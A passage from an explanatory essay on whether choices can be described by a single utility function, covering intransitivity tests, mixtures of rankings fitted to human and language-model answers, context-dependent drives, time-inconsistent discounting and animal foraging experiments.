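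A single utility function fits her average choices as badly as possible. By symmetry, the best one gives the three places the same utility, so it predicts an even split for every pair. The cyclic part accounts for all of the squared margin. If Jim knew which day each choice was made, he could fit her choices perfectly with three utility functions, or with one function over options such as "the coffee shop on a Friday". The added detail in those options would be justified because it would also let him predict next week's choices.

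Bob's professor looks more sensible. He chooses A over B and B over C nine times in ten, and A over C seven times in ten, so the ranking A, B, C matches his majority choice in every pair. But no mixture of rankings could produce these frequencies, because A would have to beat C at least eight times in ten. We can still describe him as having a single ranking and making errors, but only if he errs more often between A and C than between A and B or B and C. This is odd, since errors ought to be rarer when options are further apart in the ranking.

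### Tversky's gambles and the dispute about them

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published the best-known experiment on intransitive choice. He used five gambles, each with a single prize. From the first gamble to the fifth, the prize fell from $5 to $4 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize. He expected the same people to choose the fifth gamble over the first, because that difference in chance was too large to ignore. Their preferences would then form a cycle.

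Each participant saw all ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between, and had to pick one gamble every time. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time, and tested weak stochastic transitivity. He concluded that some participants violated it systematically, in the way he had predicted.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that Jim's professor would also fail Tversky's test. A person who used several rankings during the experiment could fail it without ever having a cyclic preference. They propose testing the triangle inequality instead. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* explains that, for up to five options, choice probabilities satisfy this inequality for every triple exactly when some mixture of rankings can produce them. The study applied the test to patients with injuries to part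 of the frontal lobe, whose choices varied from one occasion to the next but still fitted a mixture of rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and results from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and ran a new experiment. They found violations of the triangle inequality no more often than the roughly 5 percent of the time that such a test gives a false alarm by chance. They conclude that preferences are generally transitive, even among options that experimenters designed to produce cycles.

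The test is not easy to pass. For three options, choice probabilities drawn at random satisfy weak stochastic transitivity three-quarters of the time and the triangle inequality two-thirds of the time. The conclusion also concerns only transitivity at each moment. If someone's choices satisfy the triangle inequality but violate weak stochastic transitivity, no single utility function matches her majority choices, and the reanalysis replaces an intransitive preference with several transitive ones.

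Regenwetter and colleagues also show why one shouldn't simply count cycles. Suppose someone compares every pair of 102 objects, numbered 0 to 101, and prefers the higher number in all pairs but one. Her preferences contain one three-object cycle if the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, but 100 such cycles if she prefers 0 to 101. In both cases, reversing one preference makes her consistent.

Michael Birnbaum agrees that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test and that the evidence against transitivity is weak. But Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argues that the triangle inequality has a similar defect. He imagines a participant who answers all three questions once in each of 100 blocks, and constructs two records:

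| Preferences in a block | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 33 | 0 |
| C, then A, then B | 33 | 0 |
| B, then C, then A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |
| *A over B, in total* | 66 | 66 |
| *B over C, in total* | 67 | 66 |
| *C over A, in total* | 67 | 66 |

Every block in record 1 is transitive and every block in record 2 is a cycle, but the two records' totals are almost identical and both satisfy the triangle inequality. Telling the records apart therefore requires knowing which answers occur together in the same block, which cannot be recovered from Tversky's surviving data.

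Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model, in which a person's preferences, which may be cyclic, stay fixed within a block, and she makes independent errors when answering. Researchers can estimate the error rate by asking her the same question twice in a block. If she errs with probability e each time, her two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement in 18 percent of blocks implies an error rate of 10 percent. In an artificial example of 200 blocks, the totals satisfy the triangle inequality, but the best transitive version of his model fits the answer patterns badly. A version in which the person's true preferences are cyclic in two thirds of the blocks fits them almost perfectly.

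The two sides also disagree about whether a person's successive answers are independent, as the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues assumes. Birnbaum presented evidence that they are not. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply* that the false-positive rate of his independence tests is unknown, and that the tests' results do not replicate within the same participant.

New experiments have produced conflicting results. *Risky decision making* reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not reproduce his pattern, but Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way. They explain this with a model in which people compare gambles one dimension at a time. A mixture of rankings could also produce such violations, but it does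 not predict the direction of the cycle.

Other gambles may provide better evidence for true cycles. In 2018 David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna tested lotteries inspired by a paradox like that of the dice, where each lottery will probably pay more than the next, and the last will probably pay more than the first. Birnbaum reanalysed their data with his own model. Butler and Pogrebna replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* that his results generally support theirs. If so, some people have cyclic preferences that neither error nor a change of ranking explains, though perhaps only for unusual sets of options.

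### When a poor option helps another

All the tests so far compare two options at a time, and a larger menu can reveal a different failure. Suppose half of a shop's customers choose $50 headphones with fair sound, and the other half choose $100 headphones with good sound. The shop then adds a third model, which costs $120 and sounds slightly worse than the $100 model. Hardly anyone buys it, but the share of customers who choose the $100 model rises to 60 percent. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this attraction effect in 1982.

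No random utility model over the headphones can predict that the $100 pair will be chosen more often from all three pairs than from a choice between it and the $50 pair. Whenever the $100 pair has the highest utility of the three, it also has a higher utility than the $50 pair. This argument holds for any shape of noise, independent or not, and any number of rankings, as long as adding an option to the menu leaves the distribution of utilities unchanged.

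A utility model can still fit inconsistent choices if its utilities depend on the menu of options, but this change helps only if the model also predicts choices from other menus.

The reverse inference is also unsafe, because choices that fit a random utility model need not come from agents who maximise anything. In *Irrational Random Utility Models*, Caliari and Petri (2024) imagine a population in which half the diners behave like Luce and Raiffa's diner, who switched from chicken to steak when the menu also offered frogs' legs. The other half switch from steak to chicken, and nobody orders the frogs' legs. Chicken and steak each get half the orders from both menus, exactly as if half the diners always preferred chicken and the other half always preferred steak. Caliari and Petri prove that irrational choices can match a random utility model in this way only when the preferences in the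 model are sufficiently uncorrelated. One person's choices on different days could also match such a model if an observer records only the averages.

### Several rankings in language models

Language models also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and researchers often fit a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model to those answers, which assumes a single noisy ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether one such ranking is enough to describe the answers. They used seven open-weight language models and four tasks, each with 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The last task comes from Moral Machine, an online experiment in which the public judged the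 same kind of dilemma.

Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of items many times, with four wordings of the question and in both orders. Chawla and colleagues then proceeded in three steps:

1. They ranked the items by their average share of wins and took every group of three in that order. For each group, they measured how far the choice of the top item over the bottom one fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, and they averaged these shortfalls.
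2. They fitted a curve on which the chance of winning never falls as the gap in average wins grows. This stands for a single ranking with noise, without assuming the exact form of the Thurstone or Bradley-Terry curve.
3. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than the curve could explain. It also remained within a single wording and order. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

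The excess varied widely. In the tests with fixed wording and order, it was typically 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess that small can be statistically significant and still make no practical difference to how well one ranking describes the answers.

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and conclude that no single utility, however noisy, can explain the answers. This is correct under their definition, which requires independent noise with the same distribution for every item, but not for random utility models in the usual, wider sense. The customer with a variable taste for soup has one utility function with normally distributed noise, yet her shortfall is 18 percentage points. Failing the test therefore rules out a single ranking with equal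 noise, but a model with a single ranking could also fail if its noise were much larger for some items than others.

To look for several rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture. For each answer, the model first draws one of up to five components, where component k has probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows a Bradley-Terry model with that component's own utilities uₖ:

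P(A over B in component k) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × exp(uₖ(A)) / (exp(uₖ(A)) + exp(uₖ(B))).

They summarise the result with an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ), where πₖ is the weight of component k. Two components of equal weight give 2, and a component with a small weight adds little. The human answers to the moral dilemmas divide into components with weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, so the effective number is about 2.6.

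| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

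Four of these numbers are less reliable because the fitting procedure did not converge properly: those for DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo on jokes, Qwen 2.5 on the moral dilemmas and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives. The values near 5 are also less reliable, because in tests on artificial data the procedure recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

The largest human component favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals, and Gemma 4's only ranking is similar. The second largest human component favors doctors and executives instead. But the human data pool many people's answers, so they show that people disagree with one another, which can happen even if each person has one stable ranking. Each model's numbers measure variation within that model.

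Having several components doesn't always mean that a model has several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 ranks 50 cities by population, Denver is third in two components and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent mistakes about particular items "structured confusion".

There is good evidence that the mixtures capture real structure in the answers. When the researchers fitted a mixture of rankings and a single ranking to four fifths of the pairs and predicted the answers for the rest, the mixture did as well or better in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the moral dilemmas. But three facts count against the idea that a model actually uses the rankings in the mixture.

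In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one component even though the answers had failed the test for one noisy ranking. Three of the eight involved Gemma 4. Its excess shortfall was about 3 percentage points on the moral dilemmas, where the fit found one component, and about 1 point on jokes, where it found three. Something other than a mixture must explain at least some of the failures, and unequal noise is an obvious candidate. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated between items.

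Birnbaum's objection applies here too. The mixture uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, and we can't tell from these totals whether the answers came from several rankings or from cyclic preferences. The components therefore depend on assuming that each one follows a Bradley-Terry curve.

Finally, pooling answers can by itself make a mixture of rankings fit. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five other models which of two moral violations was worse. They took the choice probabilities from each model's scores for the first word of its answer, so they didn't need to repeat any question. The five models, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 60 sets of choices, each with 21 pairs. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 sets, but only 13 fitted any mixture of rankings. When Wasson and colleagues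 averaged each model's sets, four of the five models passed both tests.

Averaging could make structured inconsistency look like random error. Suppose a model always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A when the options are listed in one order, and has the opposite preferences when the order is reversed. Averaged over both orders, it chooses each option in a pair half the time. A mixture of rankings fits those averages perfectly, though it doesn't fit the answers from either order. Chawla and colleagues checked for this problem when they tested a single ranking, but they fitted the mixtures to answers pooled across wordings and orders.

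### Forced choices between options the agent can't compare

Tversky's participants and the language models had to pick one option every time. *Extracting preference relations from data* notes that if an experimenter presents every pair once and the participant always answers, the recorded preferences are complete by construction. Such an experiment can't reveal gaps in an agent's ranking, which show up in the data as something else.

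If the person who can't compare two jobs has to choose, she may pick one the first time and the other the next. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that such a person will appear irrational to an AI system that learns her preferences from her choices. The Bradley-Terry model would treat her as nearly indifferent, with some noise.

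The small-bonus test that distinguishes a gap from indifference also works with repeated choices. Suppose she always takes job A with an extra ten pounds over job A without it. She chooses A over B half the time, and adding the bonus to A doesn't change that. Strong stochastic transitivity requires her to choose A with the bonus over B every time, so she falls short by 50 percentage points. A random utility model can fit her choices if it puts B above both versions of A half the time and below both the other half. But that model describes her as changing her mind about B, when she never had a view about how B compares with A.

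Gaps of this kind might partly explain why language models often decline to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are picking at random, as Chawla and colleagues report. Chawla and colleagues include a coin toss in their mixture for this reason, but within a component, the toss has the same probability for every pair. It suits a model that guesses equally often on every pair, not one that can rank most people in the dilemmas but cannot compare a doctor with a child. Allowing "I can't compare these" as an answer would test this explanation more directly.

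Some variation may also be deliberate. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) points to growing evidence that people sometimes prefer to randomise. A diner who likes two dishes equally and alternates for variety makes no errors and has no gap in her ranking. She prefers a pattern of meals, which a utility function over single dishes cannot express.

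## How several drives can look like one utility function

A mixture of rankings describes an agent whose choices vary, but it doesn't explain why the agent uses one ranking today and another tomorrow. One explanation is that the agent has a few drives (sources of motivation such as hunger and fear) whose influence depends on context. An animal may then rank the same places differently when hungry than when frightened, even if the food and danger in each place never change.

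### Adding up the drives

In the simplest model, drive i gives each option x a fixed value vᵢ(x) and has a positive weight wᵢ(c) in context c. The agent takes the option with the highest total:

U(x, c) = w₁(c)v₁(x) + w₂(c)v₂(x) + … + wₙ(c)vₙ(x).

Within one context, these totals are a utility function. A single function over the options is exact, meaning that it reproduces the choices in every context, if the order of the totals never changes. So for any two options x and y, the sum of wᵢ(c) × (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)) must have the same sign in every context. The weights can vary between contexts, as long as two options never swap places as a result.

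Suppose an animal can spend the afternoon in an open field, a bush or its den. The field scores 10 for food and 2 for safety, the bush 4 and 6, and the den 1 and 9. Only the ratio of the two weights affects how the places rank, so let r be the weight of food divided by the weight of safety. The weighted totals are 10r + 2 for the field, 4r + 6 for the bush and r + 9 for the den. The field and the bush tie at r = 2/3, the field and the den at r = 7/9, and the bush and the den at r = 1.

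| Ratio r | Ranking | Example | Field | Bush | Den |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | den, bush, field | r = 0.5 | 7 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 2/3 to 7/9 | den, field, bush | r = 0.7 | 9 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 7/9 to 1 | field, den, bush | r = 0.9 | 11 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Above 1 | field, bush, den | r = 1.5 | 17 | 12 | 10.5 |

One ranking stays exact as r varies between 2 and 50, even though the animal's hunger changes enormously. No single ranking is exact if r varies between 0.95 and 1.05, because the bush and the den swap places at 1, but the error is small. Even if a function fixes r at 0.9, and so ranks the den above the bush, when the true value is 1.1, the bush is ahead by only 10.4 to 10.1.

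Some pairs of places never swap order as r changes. If the animal could also sit on a bare rock that scores 0 for food and 1 for safety, the rock would come last at every r because it scores lowest on both. Whether a swap changes the animal's choice depends on which places are available. The bush never comes first, so if all three places are always open, the choice changes only when r crosses 7/9.

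An experimenter who ignores hunger can find a cycle in this animal's choices. When r is 0.9, the animal picks the field over the den and the den over the bush. If r has fallen to 0.5 by the time he offers the bush or the field, it picks the bush.

But if he offers every pair many times, and hunger varies in the same way for each pair, a single ranking reappears. As r rises, any two places swap order at most once, so the animal's more frequent choice in each pair is the one it makes at its median r. Its choices at any one r form a ranking, so these majority choices do too. Suppose r is 0.5 on four days out of ten and 0.9 on the other six. The animal then chooses the field over the den on six days, the field over the bush on six, and the den over the bush on all ten. The majorities give the ranking field, den, bush, and an ordinal utility function matches all three, even though the frequencies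 violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the field to beat the bush every day.

The average r would not do as well as the median. If r is 0.5 on six days and 3 on four, its average is 1.5, which gives the ranking field, bush, den. The animal's majority choices give the reverse ranking.

So under these conditions, an agent with two drives always looks like it has one utility function if we count only its majority choices. With three drives this can fail, as it did for Jim's professor, who wanted to be near a different building each day.

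### What it costs to include the context

If we add r to the description, a single function is exact again, namely u(x, r) = r × food(x) + safety(x). Its options are of the form "the bush when r is 0.9". As with the dog that eats only when it is hungry, an observer has to measure r independently of the choice he wants to predict. If r were the number of hours since the animal's last meal divided by 10, he could use a clock. The swaps would come after 6 hours 40 minutes, 7 hours 47 minutes and 10 hours, and the clock would need to be accurate only near those times.

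Even if he can't measure r, the model rules out a lot as long as the scores for food and safety are fixed. The animal should never pick the bush when all three places are open. With ten places there are 45 pairs and so at most 45 swaps, which allows at most 46 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. The model loses this advantage if he can add drives freely. With a separate drive for each of the ten places, he can choose weights that produce any ranking, so the function again fits whatever the animal does.

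### The date as context

A reversal over time has the same structure, with the date in place of hunger. Economists usually model it by quasi-hyperbolic discounting. In the version that Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) use in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, a consumer on day 1 values the amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃ that she will consume on three days at

u(x₁) + β[δu(x₂) + δ²u(x₃)].

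On day 2 she values what is left at u(x₂) + βδu(x₃). The factor δ discounts each day of waiting, and β, which is below 1, also discounts everything after today. If β were 1, this would be ordinary exponential discounting.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, use the example of a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. If β is 0.5, δ is 0.99 and utility is equal to the amount of money, the values are:

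| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday | 0.5 × 0.99 × 16 = 7.92 | 0.5 × 0.99² × 30 = 14.70 | 30 on Wednesday |
| On Tuesday | 16 | 0.5 × 0.99 × 30 = 14.85 | 16 on Tuesday |

Each row is a utility function for one day, but no single function over the two rewards fits both days.

We can treat her interest in Tuesday's money and her interest in Wednesday's money as two drives. Let r now be the weight of Tuesday divided by the weight of Wednesday. She prefers Tuesday's 16 to Wednesday's 30 when 16r > 30, or when r is above 1.875. On Monday r is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so she prefers to wait. On Tuesday it is 1/(0.5 × 0.99), or about 2.02, so she prefers to take the 16. With exponential discounting r is 1/δ on both days, so her preference doesn't change. Miller and Yampolskiy use a different formula, which divides each reward by one plus the number of days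 until it arrives. It gives an r of 1.5 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, so her preference still reverses. But if Wednesday's reward were 40, the threshold would be 2.5. She would wait on both days, and one utility function would describe this choice exactly even though her discounting is inconsistent.

Dates are much easier to measure than hunger, so adding the date of each judgment to the description takes almost no effort. But the inconsistency may never appear in the record. On Monday she only plans to wait, and on Tuesday she takes the 16. Someone who sees only her purchases or withdrawals sees one choice, which a single utility function fits. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that plans are hard to elicit even in experiments and that ordinary spending data do not contain them.

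Economists therefore look for people who pay to restrict their own future choices. On Monday, our consumer would give up as much as 14.70 − 7.92 = 6.78 to ensure that she waits for the 30. She will do so only if she is "sophisticated", meaning that she foresees her change of mind. A naive consumer with the same β and δ expects to wait and sees no reason to pay. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of someone who would rather clean his room tomorrow than today. If he is naive, he may put it off every day, but if he is sophisticated, he might promise his roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow. To predict what such people do, we need to know their utility function for each date and what they believe about their later selves.

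This pattern is easy to find where it does not exist. Laura Blow, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford devised a test for sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumers that needs only a record of what they bought. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that some records pass the test even though no such consumer could have produced them.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that time-inconsistent preferences are not irrational by economists' usual definition, since they can be complete and transitive on each day.

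### Hunger in real animals

Biologists can test whether changing weights explain inconsistent choices by changing how hungry an animal is. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) did this with European starlings in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. They wanted to know why animals, like the headphone buyers, sometimes change their choice between two options when a poor third option, or decoy, is added.

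The birds chose between a large amount of food after a long delay and a small amount after a short delay. Both options gave 0.5 units of food per second of delay. The decoy, which was either a large late reward or a small early one, gave only 0.25. Because the birds also had to wait 60 seconds between feeding opportunities, the large decoy supplied more food over a session than the small one, despite its longer delay. Birds that trained with the large decoy were therefore less hungry, so any apparent effect of the decoy could be due to hunger.

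Schuck-Paim and colleagues separated the two by giving extra food.

| Condition | Preference for the larger, later reward |
|---|---|
| No decoy, extra food imitates the effect of each decoy on intake | Stronger when birds got less food (p < 0.01) |
| Decoys, intake allowed to differ | Stronger when birds got less food (p = 0.06) |
| Decoys, extra food makes intake equal | No detectable difference (p = 0.68) |

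When intake differed, the birds also seemed to violate a requirement of every random utility model. They chose the small early reward more often from a menu of three in one treatment than from a menu of two in the other (p = 0.049). When Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared the two menus within a treatment, so that the birds were equally hungry, they found that adding the decoy had no significant effect.

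Each group that trained with decoys had only six birds, so the experiment could easily have missed a small direct effect of the decoy. The better evidence that hunger explains the result is that extra food alone changed the birds' preferences. In the group with unequal intake, the difference between treatments also widened during a session, as the difference in food eaten grew.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues attribute the effect to the declining value of food. A bird with low reserves gains more from an extra unit than a full bird does, so it loses more by taking the poorer option. If birds make serious mistakes less often, the hungrier ones will choose the better option more consistently. Overall the starlings preferred the larger reward, and hunger changed the strength of this preference. One ordinal function may therefore have been accurate in both treatments, although a Bradley-Terry model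 would need different utilities for each.

They suggest that hunger could also explain two earlier results. In one experiment, some grey jays made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while others made 25 choices between two single raisins. The jays then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where a jay might feel less safe. The jays that had seen only single raisins chose the three more often. Their earlier choices could have biased them, but they had also collected only about 25 raisins, compared with 62 for the others, so they had more reason to take a risk for food. In the other experiment, rufous hummingbirds preferred the richer of two flowers more strongly after a poorer third one was added. They visited the poor flower about a fifth of the time. If they divided their other visits equally, visiting the poor flower would have lowered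 their average energy intake by about 6 percent. Neither experiment controlled for hunger.

Hunger can also affect choices through memory. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews experiments in which starlings learned to peck at one signal for food while hungry and at another after being fed. Both signals led to food after 10 seconds. The birds later preferred the signal they had learned about while hungry, regardless of how hungry they were when choosing. Lengthening the delay for that signal to 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds weakened the preference. Experiments with pigeons, fish and grasshoppers gave consistent results.

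A utility function over the signals can fit the choices of both hungry and full birds, because what matters is how hungry the bird was when it learned about the food, and that no longer changes. The function measures what the food was worth to the bird at that time. The choices look inconsistent if both options are described as "food after 10 seconds". We can't tell from the decoy experiment whether past or present hunger mattered, since each bird learned and chose under the same feeding conditions.

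The other options present during learning have a similar effect. In another of these experiments, starlings encountered signals one at a time. The signals meant food after 5 or 10 seconds in one setting, and after 10 or 20 seconds in another. When the birds could choose between the two 10-second signals, they preferred the one that had been the better option in its setting, and they preferred the 5-second signal to that one. A function over delays can't represent these preferences because it gives both 10-second signals the same number, but the ranking of signals is consistent. When Kacelnik's group offered a choice between the worse signal from one pair, at 10 seconds, and the better signal from another, at 14 seconds, the birds were indifferent.

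In some cases hunger makes choices more consistent without changing the ranking of foods. If it raises the value of every food by the same factor, the differences in value grow relative to random noise. This could explain the main finding of *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, in which monkeys chose between pairs of foods when sated, hungry or in between. One of them, Ada, had several cycles in her choices when sated.

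Some inconsistencies probably have nothing to do with hunger, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues accept. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans* reports that tiny worms' preferences among three odours formed a cycle at particular concentrations, and traces the cycle to interactions within single sensory neurons. The relevant context here is the other odour on offer. Still, consistent choice is common in simple animals. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* reports that the same species passes a demanding test of consistency when choosing food. It also cites an experiment in which male fruit flies ranked females from ten strains without a cycle, which would almost never happen if they chose at random.

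### Cycles that bring in more food

An animal with constant needs can also do best by choosing in a cycle. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal which gets food as fast as possible may violate transitivity when options can disappear or return. *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, from the University of Bristol, explains the result with fruits that take different amounts of time to eat. In a simplified version, an animal has 30 minutes until dark.

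| Fruit | Minutes to eat | Energy | Still there later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10 | 2 | no |
| Banana | 30 | 4 | no |
| Orange | 20 | 5 | yes |

Offered an apple or a banana, the agent should take the banana for 4 units, because it can't eat both. Offered a banana or an orange, it should take the orange for 5. But offered an apple or an orange, it should take the apple first, because it can then eat the orange too, for 7 units in total. If it starts with the orange, the apple will be gone. Its first choices form a cycle: the orange over the banana, the banana over the apple and the apple over the orange.

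The animal's choice also depends on which other fruits are available. It picks the banana when offered only an apple and a banana, but switches to the apple when someone adds an orange, because the best plan is again the apple and then the orange.

The economist Herbert Gintis replied that such choices only seem to violate transitivity, the Santa Fe Institute reported in 2014. In his view there are more than three options, and the modeller has left out the chances that each will appear or disappear. He is clearly right that the example has a better description. If the options are whole meals, the animal ranks the apple followed by the orange first, the orange alone second, the banana third and the apple alone last, and its utility function is the amount of energy. But McNamara and colleagues are also right about an observer who records only which fruit the animal picks up. That observer will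 find no utility function over fruits, and to find the one over meals must know how long each fruit takes to eat and how long it will be there.

An option can affect an animal's best choice even if the animal never uses it. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) describes cases in which an option's presence insures the animal against a run of bad luck. For example, a reliable but poor source of food nearby might make it safe to try a richer, less reliable one.

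A cycle in an animal's choices may also be bad for it. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), by the same three researchers, also considers bad decisions that are side effects of rules that perform well overall. In a laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether a cycle is such a side effect or is good for the animal. A starling that takes the quick reward may be following a rule that works in the wild, where food often disappears, but not in the laboratory.

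### Agents that do not add up their drives

In the weighted sum, every drive has some influence on every choice. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler proposed a different model in 2002, in which an agent has several rankings, or rationales, and each choice is decided by just one of them. They measured the complexity of an agent's choices by the smallest number of rankings needed to explain them all. The traveller gave three reasons for his three choices, but two rankings are enough. "Rome, mountains, home" explains why he chose Rome over the mountains and the mountains over home, and "home, Rome, mountains" explains why he chose home over Rome.

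Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proved that n − 1 rankings are always enough to account for an agent's choices among n options, even if the agent chooses differently from every menu. One way to see why is to set aside an option x that the agent does not choose from the full menu, and to give every other option a ranking that puts it first and x second. If the agent chooses an option other than x, that option's ranking accounts for the choice. If the agent chooses x, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and the missing option's ranking accounts for the choice because x is the highest option available. They also proved that as the number of options grows, nearly all possible patterns of choice need the full n − 1 rankings. An agent whose choices among ten options need only two rankings is therefore unusually orderly. The traveller's two rankings alone are not evidence of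 order, because two are enough for any pattern of choice among three options.

One can sometimes distinguish an agent that switches between drives from one that adds them up. If the foraging animal followed only one drive at a time, it would rank the places, from best to worst, as field, bush, den when following hunger and as den, bush, field when following fear. When r is 0.7, an animal that adds up its drives ranks them as den, field, bush, which neither drive produces on its own.

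Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, resembles a weighted sum spread out over time, with shifting attention and a threshold for acting. The online essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* summarises how they built it from expected utility theory in seven stages.

Suppose the animal is choosing between the field and the den, and attends to food 48 percent of the time and to safety 52 percent. Each moment it attends to food, the field gains 10 − 1 = 9 points over the den, and each moment it attends to safety, the field loses 9 − 2 = 7. On average the field gains 0.48 × 9 − 0.52 × 7 = 0.68 points each moment. A weighted sum would also favour the field, because 0.48/0.52 is about 0.92, above the swap point of 7/9. But if the animal acts on the first thing it notices, it goes to the den 52 percent of the time. If it waits until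 one place is 100 points ahead, it goes to the field about 90 percent of the time. Its usual choice therefore depends on how long it deliberates, even though its drives and their average weights are the same.

Other stages of the theory add further kinds of context. Earlier experience may give one option a head start, which favours the status quo when there is little time to decide. Consequences also attract more attention as the agent gets closer to acting, and attention tends to rise more steeply for punishments than for rewards. An animal may therefore set out for the field because of the food and turn back at its edge because of the danger.

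According to the essay, the 1993 version keeps payoffs fixed, so it explains shifts of attention but not how a meal becomes worth less to a full animal. A commenter on the essay objected that economists predict people's responses to prices quite well with a much simpler model, and doubted that success in artificial laboratory tasks justifies the extra complexity. The essay's author agreed that utility functions are sometimes a useful simplification.

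An agent might also have no values for options at all, only rules for situations. *Humans don’t generally have utility functions*, another online essay, suggests that a large set of ad hoc rules may describe people better than one huge utility function. Its author notes that people with cyclic preferences do not go round in circles forever, perhaps because they also have a general aversion to endless loops or settle the matter by some arbitrary association. (One reader proposed a committee of agents with a utility function each, an idea that a later section discusses.)

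The foraging animal's rules could be "if there is a hawk overhead, go to the den" and "if you haven't eaten since morning and there is no hawk, go to the field". These rules determine where it goes, but they don't rank the other places. If a fallen branch blocks the den while a hawk is overhead, the rules don't determine where the animal goes instead. An animal that weighs food against safety, with r below 2/3, would go to the bush. Anyone fitting a utility function to the rule-follower's choices would have to make up an order for the field and the bush.

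Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, lies between rules and drives. It describes human values as many learned influences on decisions, called shards. Past rewards have strengthened each shard, and it becomes active in contexts like those in which it formed. A baby who has enjoyed juice might first learn to reach for juice it can see, and only later learn to plan a trip to where the juice is. Several active shards can affect the same choice, much like drives whose weights are zero in most contexts. Pope and Turner argued for the theory mainly from general ideas about how brains learn. Choices alone would rarely distinguish it from a weighted sum with many drives.

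If the theory is right, one utility function could be exact across all situations that activate the same shards with about the same strength. Suppose a child's liking for juice is active only when juice is in sight. The child might walk to the kitchen instead of playing a game when the carton is on the table, but play the game when the carton is in the fridge. A utility function over "kitchen" and "game" would then be exact on either kind of day, but not on both.

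## Whether a fitted utility function predicts behaviour in new situations

A utility function fitted to the child's choices on one kind of day has poor transfer to the other, where transfer is the success of a function fitted in one kind of situation at predicting behaviour in another. Some tests of transfer are harder to pass than others. Suppose a café owner has seen a regular make 30 of the 45 possible choices between pairs of ten drinks, and has fitted a ranking to them. He could then try to predict:

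- her other 15 choices between drinks (new choices of the same kind);
- what she chooses from the same pairs when she comes with her boss (a new context);
- how long she will queue for each drink (a new kind of behaviour).

He can predict the other 15 choices as long as her answers are stable and nearly transitive. To predict how long she will queue, he also needs the ranking to reflect something that affects what she does when nobody is asking her to compare drinks.

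### Choosing a bet and pricing it

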